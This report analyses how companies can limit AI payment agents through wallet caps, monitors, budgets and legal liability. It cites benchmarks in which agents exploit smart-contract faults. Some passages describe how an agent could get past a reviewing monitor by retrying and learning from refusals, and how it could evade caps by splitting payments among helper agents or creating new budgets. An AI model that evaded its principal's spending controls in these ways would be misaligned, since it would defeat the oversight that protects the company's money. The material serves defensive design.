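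A contract that nobody can change resists intruders best, but the owner cannot repair it either. If the company found a fault in such a wallet, its only remedy would be to move the money out, and the weekly limit would apply to those transfers too. At $40,000 a week, removing $500,000 would take 13 weeks.

Before depositing any money, the company could solve this by including an emergency exit, a function that sends the whole balance to one recovery account fixed in the code. An intruder who triggered the exit would interrupt payments but could not redirect the money. The recovery account needs protection at least as strong as the wallet's, ideally with different keys and people.

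### When the checking component is down

If the policy service stops responding, the signing service can either refuse to sign (fail closed) or sign without a check (fail open). The invoice company pays about ten invoices on a working day, together worth roughly $8,000 if it uses its full weekly budget. Failing closed for a day delays those payments.

If the monitored design fails open, an attacker could overload the policy service and then request the full $500,000. Overloading a service is generally easier than taking it over, so failing open lets less capable attackers attempt the larger theft. An accidental outage would usually do no harm, because if one payment in 200 is bad, the chance of at least one bad payment among ten is about 5%. That estimate doesn't apply to a deliberate outage, because an attacker who can cause one can also choose when to submit a payment.

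The combined design reduces this risk because the wallet's code still applies the cap and the budget even if the signing service fails open. The attacker can then take at most $40,000 in a week. The company does lose the policy service's other checks, such as whether an invoice matches a purchase order.

Some agents, such as a trading agent that must add collateral to a loan in time, may lose far more than a late fee if they stop paying during an outage. For these agents, the signing service could keep a small reserve allowance, such as one that permits $1,000 a day in payments only to accounts the company has paid before. The signing service would have to count this spending itself, and an attacker could gain at most $1,000 from a one-day outage.

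A limit in a wallet's code cannot fail open in this way, because no money moves if the blockchain stops. The company may still need to pay a supplier urgently, and staff will look for another route. If that route is an unrestricted bank login that the agent or its software can reach, the outage removes the limit. A backup account with its own small balance would let staff make the payment without exposing the rest of the money.

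## How each limit holds up as agents become more capable

The invoice company will probably replace its agent's model several times while the code of its wallet stays the same. The argument that a built-in limit will survive those changes has three steps:

1. The wallet compares each payment with the cap, and this does not require any understanding of how the agent chose the payment.
2. A more capable agent therefore meets the same cap.
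3. The most the company can lose therefore stays the same.

To test the argument, let S be the set of payment sequences that the wallet's code accepts. Let F(c) be the sequences in S that an agent of capability c can find, whether it acts on its own account or for an attacker. Then:

largest loss in F(c) ≤ largest loss in S

Capability does not appear on the right-hand side, so no agent can exceed the ceiling, however capable it is. But S contains every sequence the code accepts, and a fault in the code can add sequences that empty the account. F(c) also grows as c rises, so losses can rise towards the ceiling even if the ceiling stays fixed. The ceiling also applies to only one account, and a company may run many agents.

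### Faults in the enforcing code

Researchers measure the first problem by giving an AI agent a simulated blockchain and checking whether it can take money from a faulty contract. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues introduced SCONE-bench, which uses 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm followed with EVMbench, built from 120 faults that human auditors had reported, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) added 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model it tested. The two newest sets of results are in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which updated SCONE-bench, and *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

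| Test | What the agents faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, late 2025 | 20 contracts robbed after June 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | A selection of faults from past audits | GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 recent thefts, five agents | No profitable exploit in 110 pairings of agent and theft |
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | 12 contracts with thefts reported since January 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 |
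| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 200 past thefts, with the faulty function named | GPT-5.5 took, on average, 43.7% of the original thief's profit |

Within a year, the share of SCONE-bench's most recent contracts that agents exploited rose from 2% to 56%. In the May update, Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the total has doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5, but that figure is fragile because a few high-value contracts dominate the total. In the original study, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money. All the contracts also had a known fault, so the success rates do not measure how common faults are in contracts generally.

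The March result of zero is hard to reconcile with the May result of twelve out of twelve. Peng and colleagues made their agents obtain the tokens they needed for the attack, while the original SCONE-bench supplied a million tokens, the contract's source code and up to eight attempts. Mythos Preview is also a stronger model than any in the March test. But older models exploited some of the same 12 contracts, so the set-up probably explains part of the gap. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits contracts, also warned that the models' training data may have included EVMbench's faults, and argued that a fault should count as valid only if others can reproduce the attack.

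Another test is more worrying for the invoice company because nobody knew of a fault beforehand. Xiao and colleagues had two models search 2,849 recently launched token contracts, and each found two new faults, worth $3,694 in total. For GPT-5, the search cost $1.22 per contract, or $1,738 for each faulty contract it found. A real thief used one of the two faults four days after the discovery.

At that price, an attacker breaks even on a fault that yields $1,738. The company's prefunded balance of $40,000 is 23 times as much. A small balance limits the loss, but this one isn't too small to be worth attacking. The comparison is rough, because new tokens may contain more mistakes than an established wallet. But thousands of customers may use the same wallet code, and an attacker needs to search it only once.

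### Do the results apply to wallets?

Many of the contracts in these tests run tokens, exchanges or lending services, whose rules are more complicated than a spending cap. But EVMbench also includes two smart-contract wallets in which human auditors had found serious faults. Peng and colleagues tried 26 combinations of model and supporting software. One found the fault in Coinbase's wallet, but none found either fault in Sequence's. The Sequence faults concerned signatures and temporary sessions, which restricted keys also rely on. Claude Opus 4.6 marked part of the faulty mechanism as secure. Neither a thief nor a company checking its own wallet would have found these faults using the models that missed them.

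AI tools have since helped people find faults in the rules of whole payment networks. In February 2026, a researcher and an AI tool found a flaw in a proposed change to the XRP Ledger, a blockchain used for payments. According to XRPL Labs' *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (2026), the flaw would have let an attacker move money from other people's accounts without their keys, but the network had not yet activated the change.

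Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026) reports that Taylor Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8 to find a fault in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides transaction details. The fault was in a live system dating from 2022, where a check did not enforce the rule it appeared to enforce. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit coins undetected. Developers finished repairing the fault four days after its discovery.

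These cases weaken the first step of the argument. Whether a payment exceeds a cap doesn't depend on the agent, but confidence that the code checks this correctly depends on who has looked for mistakes and with what tools. Unchanged code that was hard to break in 2022 may be easy to break in 2026.

*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that owners of software on public blockchains cannot assume they will be able to repair a fault after someone reports it, as owners of ordinary software usually can. Projects there commonly publish their code, and attackers can examine live contracts with their own agents. Of the 541 robbed contracts collected by Huang and colleagues, only 153 used a design that lets the owner replace the code. The owners of the other 388, or 72%, would have had to move to a new contract. Publicizing a fault before the owner has dealt with it is dangerous,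 because agents exploit faults more reliably when they know where to look. In EVMbench, hints about a fault's location raised agents' success at exploiting it from 63% to 96%.

Thieves often have easier options than exploiting a fault in the code. Xakep's *DeFi-проекты потеряли $1,3 млрд из-за взломов в 2026 году* (2026) reports that decentralised finance services, which run on smart contracts, lost at least $1.3 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Stolen keys and administrators' access overtook faulty contracts as the main cause for the first time. A 2024 audit had noted the mechanism that thieves later used against Drift, but rated the risk as minor because only an administrator could trigger it. Even a wallet with flawless code therefore needs delays and separate approvers for changes to its limits.

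### Using more of what the limits allow

Even if the wallet's code is correct, an attacker today might get three forged invoices for $900 each paid before someone notices, and take $2,700. A more capable attacker might imitate real suppliers more convincingly, get 20 invoices for $1,990 each paid in a week, and take $39,800. The loss is almost fifteen times larger, although the company has not changed any limit.

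SCONE-bench offers some evidence that an agent's ability affects how much it steals as well as how likely it is to succeed. Two models exploited the same fault in one contract. GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking more of the places where the fault occurred. Each counts as one success in a table of success rates. The dishonest exchange in Ghosh's tests likewise came within 10% of the session budget without breaking a rule.

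An honest agent can also use the freedom its limits leave in ways its principal dislikes. If the company asks its agent to earn discounts for early payment, the agent may pay a $1,900 invoice before the goods arrive to save 2%, or $38. The company then can't withhold the money if the goods are faulty. A more capable agent would find more such savings, because neither the cap nor the budget accounts for the value of waiting.

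The third step of the argument therefore holds for the worst possible loss but not for the likely loss. If attackers are weak, the company might treat losing its entire $40,000 budget as a remote possibility and set the budget generously. As attackers improve, it should choose a budget it can afford to lose in full.

### Several agents within their own limits

Separate budgets add up, so an attacker who can influence ten agents with $40,000 a week each could take $400,000 a week. If each agent has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given week, and a compromised agent loses its whole budget, the expected loss is $20,000 a week whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all $400,000 in one week is about one in ten trillion. But if all ten agents use the same model and one attack works on every copy, the chance is 5%.

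Separate limits also let agents split payments without any attacker involved. An agent that needs a $9,000 machine could ask four others to help, with each of the five paying the seller $1,800, which is below the $2,000 cap. A more capable agent is more likely to find this solution, and may treat it as a sensible way to finish the task. The company can stop it by having all the agents draw on one account that caps total spending for each payee as well as for each agent. It should also prevent the agents from creating new budgets, since an agent that can start ten helpers with their own money has in effect raised its own limit.

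### Monitors and a stronger agent

A policy engine, like a wallet, checks payments with arithmetic that works the same way however capable the agent is. It also leaves the agent the same freedom to act within the limits. But it normally runs on ordinary servers, which may become easier to break into as attackers' models improve.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests models against 100 web services without showing them the code, which is roughly the situation of an outsider attacking a policy engine. The leader, Claude Opus 5, fully solved 22. This probably understates the threat, because Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests. Newer models are also better at attacking software whose faults they know. Cheng and colleagues describe a test of 898 known faults in widely used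 programs. Mythos Preview successfully exploited the intended fault 157 times, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had switched off some standard defences, so real systems should be harder to break.

A reviewing model has a more basic difficulty, because it has to judge proposals from an agent that may be more capable than it is. Let m be the chance that the reviewer approves one bad payment. If the agent can make k independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

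1 − (1 − m)^k

If the monitor misses 7% of attacks, as Anthropic's command reviewer did, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 52% chance of getting at least one through. If the company suspends the agent after three blocked proposals, the chance falls to 20%. Both figures may be too low for a capable agent, because it can learn from each refusal and improve its next attempt. The company could withhold the reviewer's reasons, but then an honest agent could not correct its mistakes. Suspending the agent early disrupts ordinary work less than withholding reasons does.

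The difference in ability between the agent and the reviewer matters most when the reviewer has to judge whether an explanation sounds plausible, and matters little when the reviewer only has to check an account number against the supplier's record, which is equally easy whoever proposed the payment. As the agent improves, the company should therefore give the reviewer more evidence that the agent can't control and ask for fewer judgments about plausibility. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting, had become harder to monitor, which is another reason not to make approval depend on the agent's own explanation.

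The company can also upgrade the reviewer. A reviewer that checks 200 payments a month does far less work than the agent, so the company may be able to afford a stronger model for it. A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent would be as capable as the agent, but could miss the same problems.

Peng and colleagues provide a small test of whether newer reviewers are harder to deceive. They asked three models to grade incorrect security reports that began with text claiming the findings were right. GPT-5 accepted four of 120, and two newer models accepted one each. The difference could be due to chance. One report misled all three models, probably because it resembled a correct one too closely.

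Better AI also increases the number of items that need review. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes this on platforms that pay researchers to find faults. One platform, HackenProof, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times the number in December. Researchers found more genuine faults with AI, but they also sent more invalid and duplicate reports, and HackenProof now lets AI sort 70% of submissions without a person. A finance manager could end up in the same position if AI makes convincing invoices easy to produce.

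### Better models and wider mandates

Some newer models resist manipulation better, but the tests on AP2 agents found that resistance varied widely and that one model was much easier to mislead than its predecessor. Better resistance makes losses less frequent but does not change how much an attacker can take when an attack succeeds.

Suppose a new model cuts the invoice company's bad payments from one a month to one every ten months. The company might respond by raising its cap from $2,000 to $20,000. If each bad payment equals the cap, the average loss stays at $2,000 a month, but the largest single loss is ten times as large.

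The company would have good reasons to raise the cap. If 10% of its 200 monthly invoices exceed $2,000 and each of those takes a person 15 minutes, the exceptions take five hours a month. If a better agent lets the company handle 2,000 invoices a month, the exceptions would take 50 hours, and the company would lose much of the benefit of delegating. An agent that works unattended for longer also needs more money at the start. At $40,000 a week, a 13-week task needs $520,000, which is more than the company has in the account.

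A clean record is weak evidence for widening a mandate. After 2,400 payments without a bad one, the true rate of bad payments could still be as high as about one in 800, at 95% confidence. At 2,000 payments a month, that would mean two or three bad payments every month. The record also comes from a period when an attacker could gain at most $2,000 per payment. Raising the cap to $20,000 may attract more capable attackers than the agent has been tested against.

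Ng quotes Mike Blank of the blockchain company R3, who expects hacks to rise sharply in 2027 and advises companies to focus more on the damage a single breach can cause than on the number of attacks. For a company expanding its agent's mandate, that means dividing the agent's authority. The company could set higher caps for a few established suppliers and keep the $2,000 cap for everyone else. It could also release the money for a 13-week task one week at a time, after a short review, so that a longer task does not put more money at risk.

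### Settings to revise as capability rises

A company should review its limits whenever it changes the agent's model and when a much stronger model becomes available to attackers. The table shows what might change at the invoice company.

| Setting | Why capability affects it | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Per-payment cap | Useful work involves larger payments, and a successful attacker takes more of what the cap allows | Raise it only for named accounts with a payment history |
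| Budget | The likely loss moves closer to the maximum | Set it at a sum the company can afford to lose |
| Duration | Agents work longer between reviews | Make authority expire at each review, even if the task continues |
| Number of agents | One attack may work on every copy of a model | Add a budget that all the agents share |
| Verification of the enforcing code | Faults become cheaper to find | Test the code again with each much stronger model |

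Companies may neglect the last of these because the code has not changed since its audit. Testing it again is cheap. GPT-5.5's runs in the exploitation part of CyberChainBench cost $2.39 per case. But people still have to examine the results. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes an AI auditor that found a critical fault in a cryptographic library. The firm's staff then had to confirm that an attacker could exploit the fault and work out which projects it affected.

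A test that finds no faults gives only limited reassurance. The best agent in Peng and colleagues' study missed 7 of the 20 recent faults it was graded on. Repairs need testing as well. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5's patches blocked the original attack in 47.9% of cases, but only 23.4% of them also let all the past legitimate transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of the attacks but preserved legitimate use in only 1.1% of cases. A wallet repaired in that way would protect the company's money but make almost no payments, so the company should run old, genuine invoices through any repaired wallet before relying on it.

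A mathematical proof that the cap holds may be practical for code that only compares amounts with the cap and keeps a running total. A correct proof doesn't lose value as attackers improve, unlike a search for faults. It has to cover every way money can leave the wallet, including allowances and changes to the code.

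## Choosing between them: expected cost, reversibility and liability

The invoice company can compare a built-in cap with a monitor by estimating what each would cost in an average month. The estimate has to include the money the company still loses, the staff time spent on payments that turn out to be genuine, and the price of running the monitor.

### A monthly cost model

The figures below are illustrative. A review at $15 is 15 minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour.

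| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Bad payments attempted in a month | 1 |
| G | Good payments in a month | 199 |
| s | Size of a bad payment if nothing limits it | $40,000 or $1,500 |
| c | The cap | $2,000 |
| h | Share of good payments over the cap | 4% |
| k | Cost of one review | $15 |
| r | Share of bad payments the monitor catches | 90% |
| f | Share of good payments the monitor flags | 2% |
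| M | Monthly running cost of the monitor | $500 |

If min(s, c) is the smaller of s and c, the monthly costs are:

cap = B × min(s, c) + G × h × k

monitor = B × (1 − r) × s + G × f × k + M

both = B × (1 − r) × min(s, c) + G × (h + f) × k + M

Suppose the bad payment would be $40,000 without a limit. With a cap, an attacker who knows about it asks for $2,000 instead, and the company loses that amount. About eight good invoices also exceed the cap, and approving them costs $119, so the total cost with the cap is $2,119. The monitor lets one bad payment in ten through, for an expected loss of $4,000. Four false alarms add $60 and running the monitor adds $500, so the total cost with the monitor is $4,560.

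| Design | Bad payment of $40,000 | Bad payment of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $40,000 | $1,500 |
| Cap | $2,119 | $1,619 |
| Monitor | $4,560 | $710 |
| Both | $879 | $829 |

For the $1,500 payment, the cap is worse than no limit, because it stops nothing and sends eight good invoices a month to a person. For the $40,000 payment, the monitor would have to catch about 96% of bad payments to match the cap. The 4% it missed would lose about $1,560 a month, the difference between the cap's $2,119 and the $560 the monitor costs before losses. If a bad payment could take the whole $500,000 in the account, the monitor would have to catch 99.7%.

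The same formulas give the cheapest design for any size of bad payment. Below about $620 the cheapest choice is no limit, between $620 and about $3,200 it is the monitor alone, and above that it is both. At these prices the cap alone is never the cheapest, because adding the monitor costs $560 and prevents $1,800 of the $2,000 in losses that the cap allows. That would change if the monitor's running cost rose above about $1,740 a month.

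### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the person who approves invoices over the cap never approves a fraudulent one. If that person approves more than 5% of them, an attacker expects to gain more by requesting the full $40,000 than by taking a guaranteed $2,000. At 10%, the expected loss is $4,000 and the cap costs $4,119 a month. Above about 11%, the cap costs more than the monitor. A company with a low cap therefore depends heavily on how well it reviews larger invoices.

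Some bad payments are mistakes, such as an extra zero, and nobody adjusts them to fit under the cap. The cap stops them outright, so the model overstates the cap's cost where errors are more common than attacks. The model probably understates the monitor's cost in the combined design, since a forged invoice for $2,000 looks more ordinary than one for $40,000 and may be harder to catch. It also leaves out the possibility that an attacker takes over a component, which can make a monitored limit worthless.

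An average also doesn't show how much costs vary from month to month. With the monitor alone, the company pays $560 every month and, in one month out of ten on average, loses a further $40,000. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is 72%. A company that could not survive losing $40,000 might sensibly choose the cap even if the monitor had the lower average cost.

### When the attacker repeats the payment

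So far, the attacker has tried once. Suppose instead that the attacker keeps trying until someone intervenes or a built-in budget of $40,000 runs out, and that the company suspends the agent the first time the monitor catches a bad payment.

With the cap alone, the attacker can take the whole budget in 20 payments of $2,000, and the month costs $40,119. The monitor alone still costs $4,560, because the attacker's best plan is to ask for $40,000 at once and accept a 90% chance of being caught. The monitor is now cheaper than the cap unless someone stops the attacker within two payments.

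With both limits, the attacker has to get past the monitor for each $2,000 payment. The expected number of successful payments is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on, or about 0.11, so the expected loss is $222 and the month costs about $901. The cap does little on its own against a patient attacker, but it helps when combined with the monitor because the attacker risks being stopped at every payment.

This result depends on the monitor judging each payment independently. If it has a blind spot for one type of forgery, it will miss all 20 invoices or none of them, and the expected loss rises to $4,000. The result depends even more on the suspension, because an attacker who can keep trying after each refusal will eventually empty the budget, although this would take about 200 attempts and set off about 180 alarms.

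### Conditions that change the answer

The cost of a cap depends on how many good invoices exceed it. If 40% of them exceeded $2,000 instead of 4%, having a person approve those invoices would cost $1,194 a month, which is still affordable at this volume. A person could even approve all 200 invoices for $3,000 a month, less than the monitor costs when bad payments are $40,000, provided the person kept reading them. At 2,000 invoices a month, the same work would cost $30,000, and the company would have gained little by delegating payments to an agent.

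Payment volume also determines whether a monitor is worth its fixed cost. If bad payments are $1,500 each and make up one in 200, the monitor pays for itself above about 78 payments a month. A company that makes fewer payments would do better to buy monitoring from a bank or card issuer that spreads the cost over many customers.

Delay can cost more than the reviewer's time. If the company also loses a $100 prompt-payment discount each time it stops a good invoice, each stop costs $115. The cap's eight exceptions then cost $915 a month and the monitor's four false alarms cost $458. When delay is expensive, the company should prefer whichever limit stops fewer good payments, and should use fixed rules for anything that has to happen in seconds.

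The case for a built-in limit is strongest against attackers who adapt, because the company can rely on the limit without knowing how good its monitor is. If attackers learned to evade the monitor completely, the cost of a single $40,000 attack would rise from $4,560 to $40,560 with the monitor alone, but only from $879 to $2,679 with both.

### Payments that the company can reverse

If the company usually recovers a share v of what it loses, the expected loss in each formula becomes (1 − v) times the original, plus the cost of recovering the money. The table assumes v = 0.8 and ignores the recovery cost.

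| Design | Bad payment of $40,000 | Bad payment of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $8,000 | $300 |
| Cap | $519 | $419 |
| Monitor | $1,360 | $590 |
| Both | $719 | $709 |

The cap alone is now the cheapest defence against the $40,000 payment. It leaves an average loss of $400, so a monitor that costs $560 a month is no longer worth adding. With these figures, the monitor stops being worth adding once the company recovers more than about 69% of its losses.

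Recovery depends on noticing the loss before the dispute deadline. A company that pays by card can replace some checks before payment with a cheaper check afterwards, such as matching every charge to an order each week. For an irreversible blockchain transfer, v is usually zero.

The money that one party recovers usually comes from another. When a cardholder wins a dispute, the merchant typically loses the sale and sometimes the goods. A company deciding how much to spend on limits therefore needs to know which losses it would have to bear under the law and its contracts.

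### Who bears the loss under US law

Three sets of US rules cover most payments an agent might make. The table is based on *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association (a trade group for retail banks), and a law firm's alert on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary.

| Payment | Rule | What protects the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's bank account, including by debit card | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | Liability for unauthorised transfers stops at $50 if the consumer reports within two days of discovering them and $500 if within 60 days, with no limit after that |
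| Consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | Liability for unauthorised use stops at $50, and the consumer can dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed |
| Commercial payment order, and any wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The bank must follow a commercially reasonable security procedure, in good faith |

Suppose a consumer gives an agent debit card details and tells it to spend no more than $100, and it spends $900. The bank normally has to prove that a transfer was authorised. But a consumer who gives someone else the means to pay can be responsible for all the payments that person makes, including those that exceed what the consumer allowed.

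Lawyers disagree about whether this exception covers software. According to the alert on Mondaq, the law on disputes between users and their banks is largely settled. Under that reading, a user who hands credentials to a third party, human or AI, is liable for the result unless the user had told the bank that the authority was withdrawn or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the exception's application to AI agents unclear at best. In the example, the consumer loses $900 if the exception applies and as little as $50 if it doesn't. Until a court or regulator decides, a consumer who wants to stop an agent should notify both the bank and the company that provides the agent.

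Credit cards give the user further protection if a payment limit fails, but an issuer can hold the cardholder responsible if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when the cardholder's conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe that the agent may act. That standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that did not arrive as agreed, whether the cardholder or the agent chose them. The card networks also voluntarily promise that cardholders will not have to pay for unauthorised transactions.

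Merchants have reason to dislike this arrangement. According to the alert, a consumer who simply dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to describe it as a problem with delivery or acceptance. Merchants with many such disputes risk penalties or the loss of their payment processor. Large merchants can shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

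The choice of payment method can therefore matter as much as the amount. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that agents seeking lower fees may route payments through newer systems, such as stablecoins, which may lack the protections of card networks. A mandate that allows "up to $200" by any method would let the agent give up the user's right to dispute a purchase in order to save a dollar in fees. Users should restrict the method too, which AP2's payment mandates allow.

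**Commercial payments.** The invoice company gets much less protection. If its bank follows the agreed security procedure in good faith, a payment order generally binds the company even if nobody there authorised it. If an agent signs in with the correct credentials and sends $40,000 to a thief, the company probably bears the loss. A cap in the company's own policy service doesn't bind the bank, which never agreed to it. If the company and the bank write the cap into the security procedure, a bank that ignored the cap would have difficulty claiming that it followed the procedure. The bank can also enforce the cap when the company's software fails.

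That leaves claims against the company that provides the agent. The alert on Mondaq describes these as the real risk because no statute settles them, so courts would have to decide each case on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition. A spending limit does not settle who should pay for an in-policy loss like this.

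A later article on Mondaq advises companies to check in advance what their contracts say about an agent that exceeds its instructions or falls under an attacker's control. It also recommends checking whether those contracts give access to the agent's logs and whether cyber and crime insurance would cover a payment an agent initiated. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* suggests that providers willing to settle liability could win corporate customers' trust.

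### The card networks' rules for agents

On 18 April 2026, Visa released a framework for payments by agents (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to their alert on Mondaq, a company that lets users buy through AI agents must register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Compliance probably protects the company from network fines, but it doesn't prevent a user from suing the company for exceeding the user's instructions.

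TinyFish, a vendor's newsletter, quotes Visa's rules as making cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". If that wording applies literally, a cardholder might be unable to dispute an agent's purchase as unauthorised but could still have a claim against a provider that failed to enforce a $100 limit. The newsletter adds that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute code for agents, so someone whose agent misunderstood an instruction has to fit the complaint into a category written for purchases by people. Chargebacks911, which sells dispute software, makes a similar complaint in The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*, saying that existing procedures focus on what a cardholder chose to do.

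American Express has gone further by promising to cover some errors by agents. Kiplinger reports that the company already offers this protection, but American Express's own wording, quoted by ABC Money, places it "in the future". The protection would apply only if a registered agent had sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions and the customer had first tried to return the goods where possible.

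These rules affect who should pay for a monitor. On a $900 purchase, a cardholder whose loss is capped at $50 has little financial reason to buy one, while an issuer or merchant that would lose the other $850 has a strong reason. For commercial transfers, the company bears most of the risk and has to arrange its own checks.

### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051; U.S. Senate, 2026) would regulate agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending there.

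The bill would require platforms to admit agents that users have authorised, on the same terms as the users. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. Their agents would have to follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and keep auditable records in real time. A provider certified by a recognised body would be presumed to comply, though an opponent could rebut this with evidence.

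Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not specify how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. It also does not specify when an agent can legally bind its user. If the bill became law, a user would have clearer evidence of what the agent did and a clearer standard to hold the provider to, but the questions about authority under Regulations E and Z would remain. Because the bill focuses on consumers' agents, it would probably do little for a company that pays suppliers by bank transfer.

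### Limits that the other party can see

A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) uses this example to show what the retailer and the agent's provider can each verify. The retailer receives a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier for all kinds of tasks. The instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider, so the retailer has no way to know that it exists.

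Whether the seller can see the limit matters because of apparent authority. In ordinary agency law, a principal who makes someone appear authorized cannot usually rely on a private instruction to escape a deal with a seller who knew nothing of it. A seller who knew of the limit cannot reasonably claim to have believed the agent had authority to exceed it. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium debated whether these principles apply to software. If courts apply them by analogy, a limit the seller can see would change who is likely to bear the loss, while a private limit would mainly help the user in a claim against the agent's provider.

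Luitel proposes turning the user's request into a signed record that links the user's account, the agent and the task with specific limits, such as "no purchase". The retailer would check the record before accepting the order, and every company involved would store the same task reference. AP2's mandates already provide part of this, since they can prove what limits a user approved. AP2 does not specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence.

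Suppliers may not know about a limit built into the payment instruction, even if a bank enforces it, and a company can email suppliers a limit that no software enforces. Suppose the invoice company's agent orders a $9,000 machine and pays a $2,000 deposit, exactly at the cap. A seller who reasonably believed the agent could place the order may still demand the other $7,000. To prevent this, the company has to tell suppliers how much the agent may order, as well as limiting how much it may pay.

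Publishing a limit also gives sellers information they can exploit. A seller who knows that an agent may pay up to $2,000 for a printer has less reason to offer one for $1,400. AP2 partly avoids this because the payment mandate does not go to the merchant. The company could also tell sellers that no order binds it until its payment provider confirms that the order is within the mandate. That would put them on notice that a limit exists without revealing the amount.

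Even a visible limit helps only if the company can prove what the limit was. *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, argues that many disputes will depend on whose version of events the evidence supports. The company should keep the original request, the mandate and the seller's acceptance together until after the other side's deadline for bringing a claim.

### Micropayments, invoices, shopping and trading

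An agent that buys data through x402 might make 100,000 payments of one cent in a month. A monitor that flagged 2% of them for review at $15 each would cost $30,000 to protect $1,000. A review is worth its cost only if:

chance that the payment is bad × amount at risk > cost of the review

When 18% of alarms are real, as at the invoice company, a payment has to exceed about $81 for a review to be worth its cost. Micropayments therefore need a small prefunded balance, such as $40 a day, and a policy engine that refuses duplicate purchases without human review. Mastercard advertises automatic spending limits like these in its Agent Pay for Machines service, which covers cards and stablecoins. Statistical monitoring can still help if it looks for suspicious patterns across thousands of payments and suspends the agent when it finds one, because a single review then covers all the payments.

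Supplier invoices justify both kinds of limit because they are large enough that reviewing them saves more than it costs, and a bank transfer to a thief may be unrecoverable. If five of the eight legitimate invoices over $2,000 each month came from known suppliers with their own higher caps, the cost of approving exceptions would fall from $119 to about $45. The cap should also be part of the company's agreement with its bank. With the cap in place, the monitor is used to find forged invoices small enough to pass it.

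A household that lets an agent shop knows only roughly what it wants and makes too few purchases to justify its own monitor. It can set a maximum close to the expected price and approve the choice itself when the description is vague. In Kiplinger, the head of an identity-verification company advises giving the agent a separate checking account with a limited balance. This caps the loss, but the household gives up the right to dispute poor goods that comes with a credit card. A virtual credit card with a low limit and a single permitted merchant caps the loss in a similar way, keeps that right, and includes the issuer's fraud monitoring.

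In trading, time-sensitive limits need to be built into the order. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 trades a month and expects to earn $20 on each, but only if it executes within a second. If a monitor wrongly holds 2% of them for human review, each false alarm costs $15 for the review and $20 for the trade, because the opportunity has passed by the time the review ends. That comes to $700 a month. A limit price or a minimum output applies at the moment of execution and adds no delay. However, an agent can lose money steadily through trades that each execute at an acceptable price, so the account also needs limits on cumulative losses and position size.

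The monitor is more useful after the trades, when it can look for a run of unusual losses or repeated dealings with one counterparty and suspend the agent. It has to act quickly because the company cannot return a losing position as it could a faulty printer, and the rules on undelivered goods do not help. The later article on Mondaq also raises the question of how a firm whose agent trades through a brokerage account will meet its duties to supervise the trading and keep records of it, which spending limits do not address.
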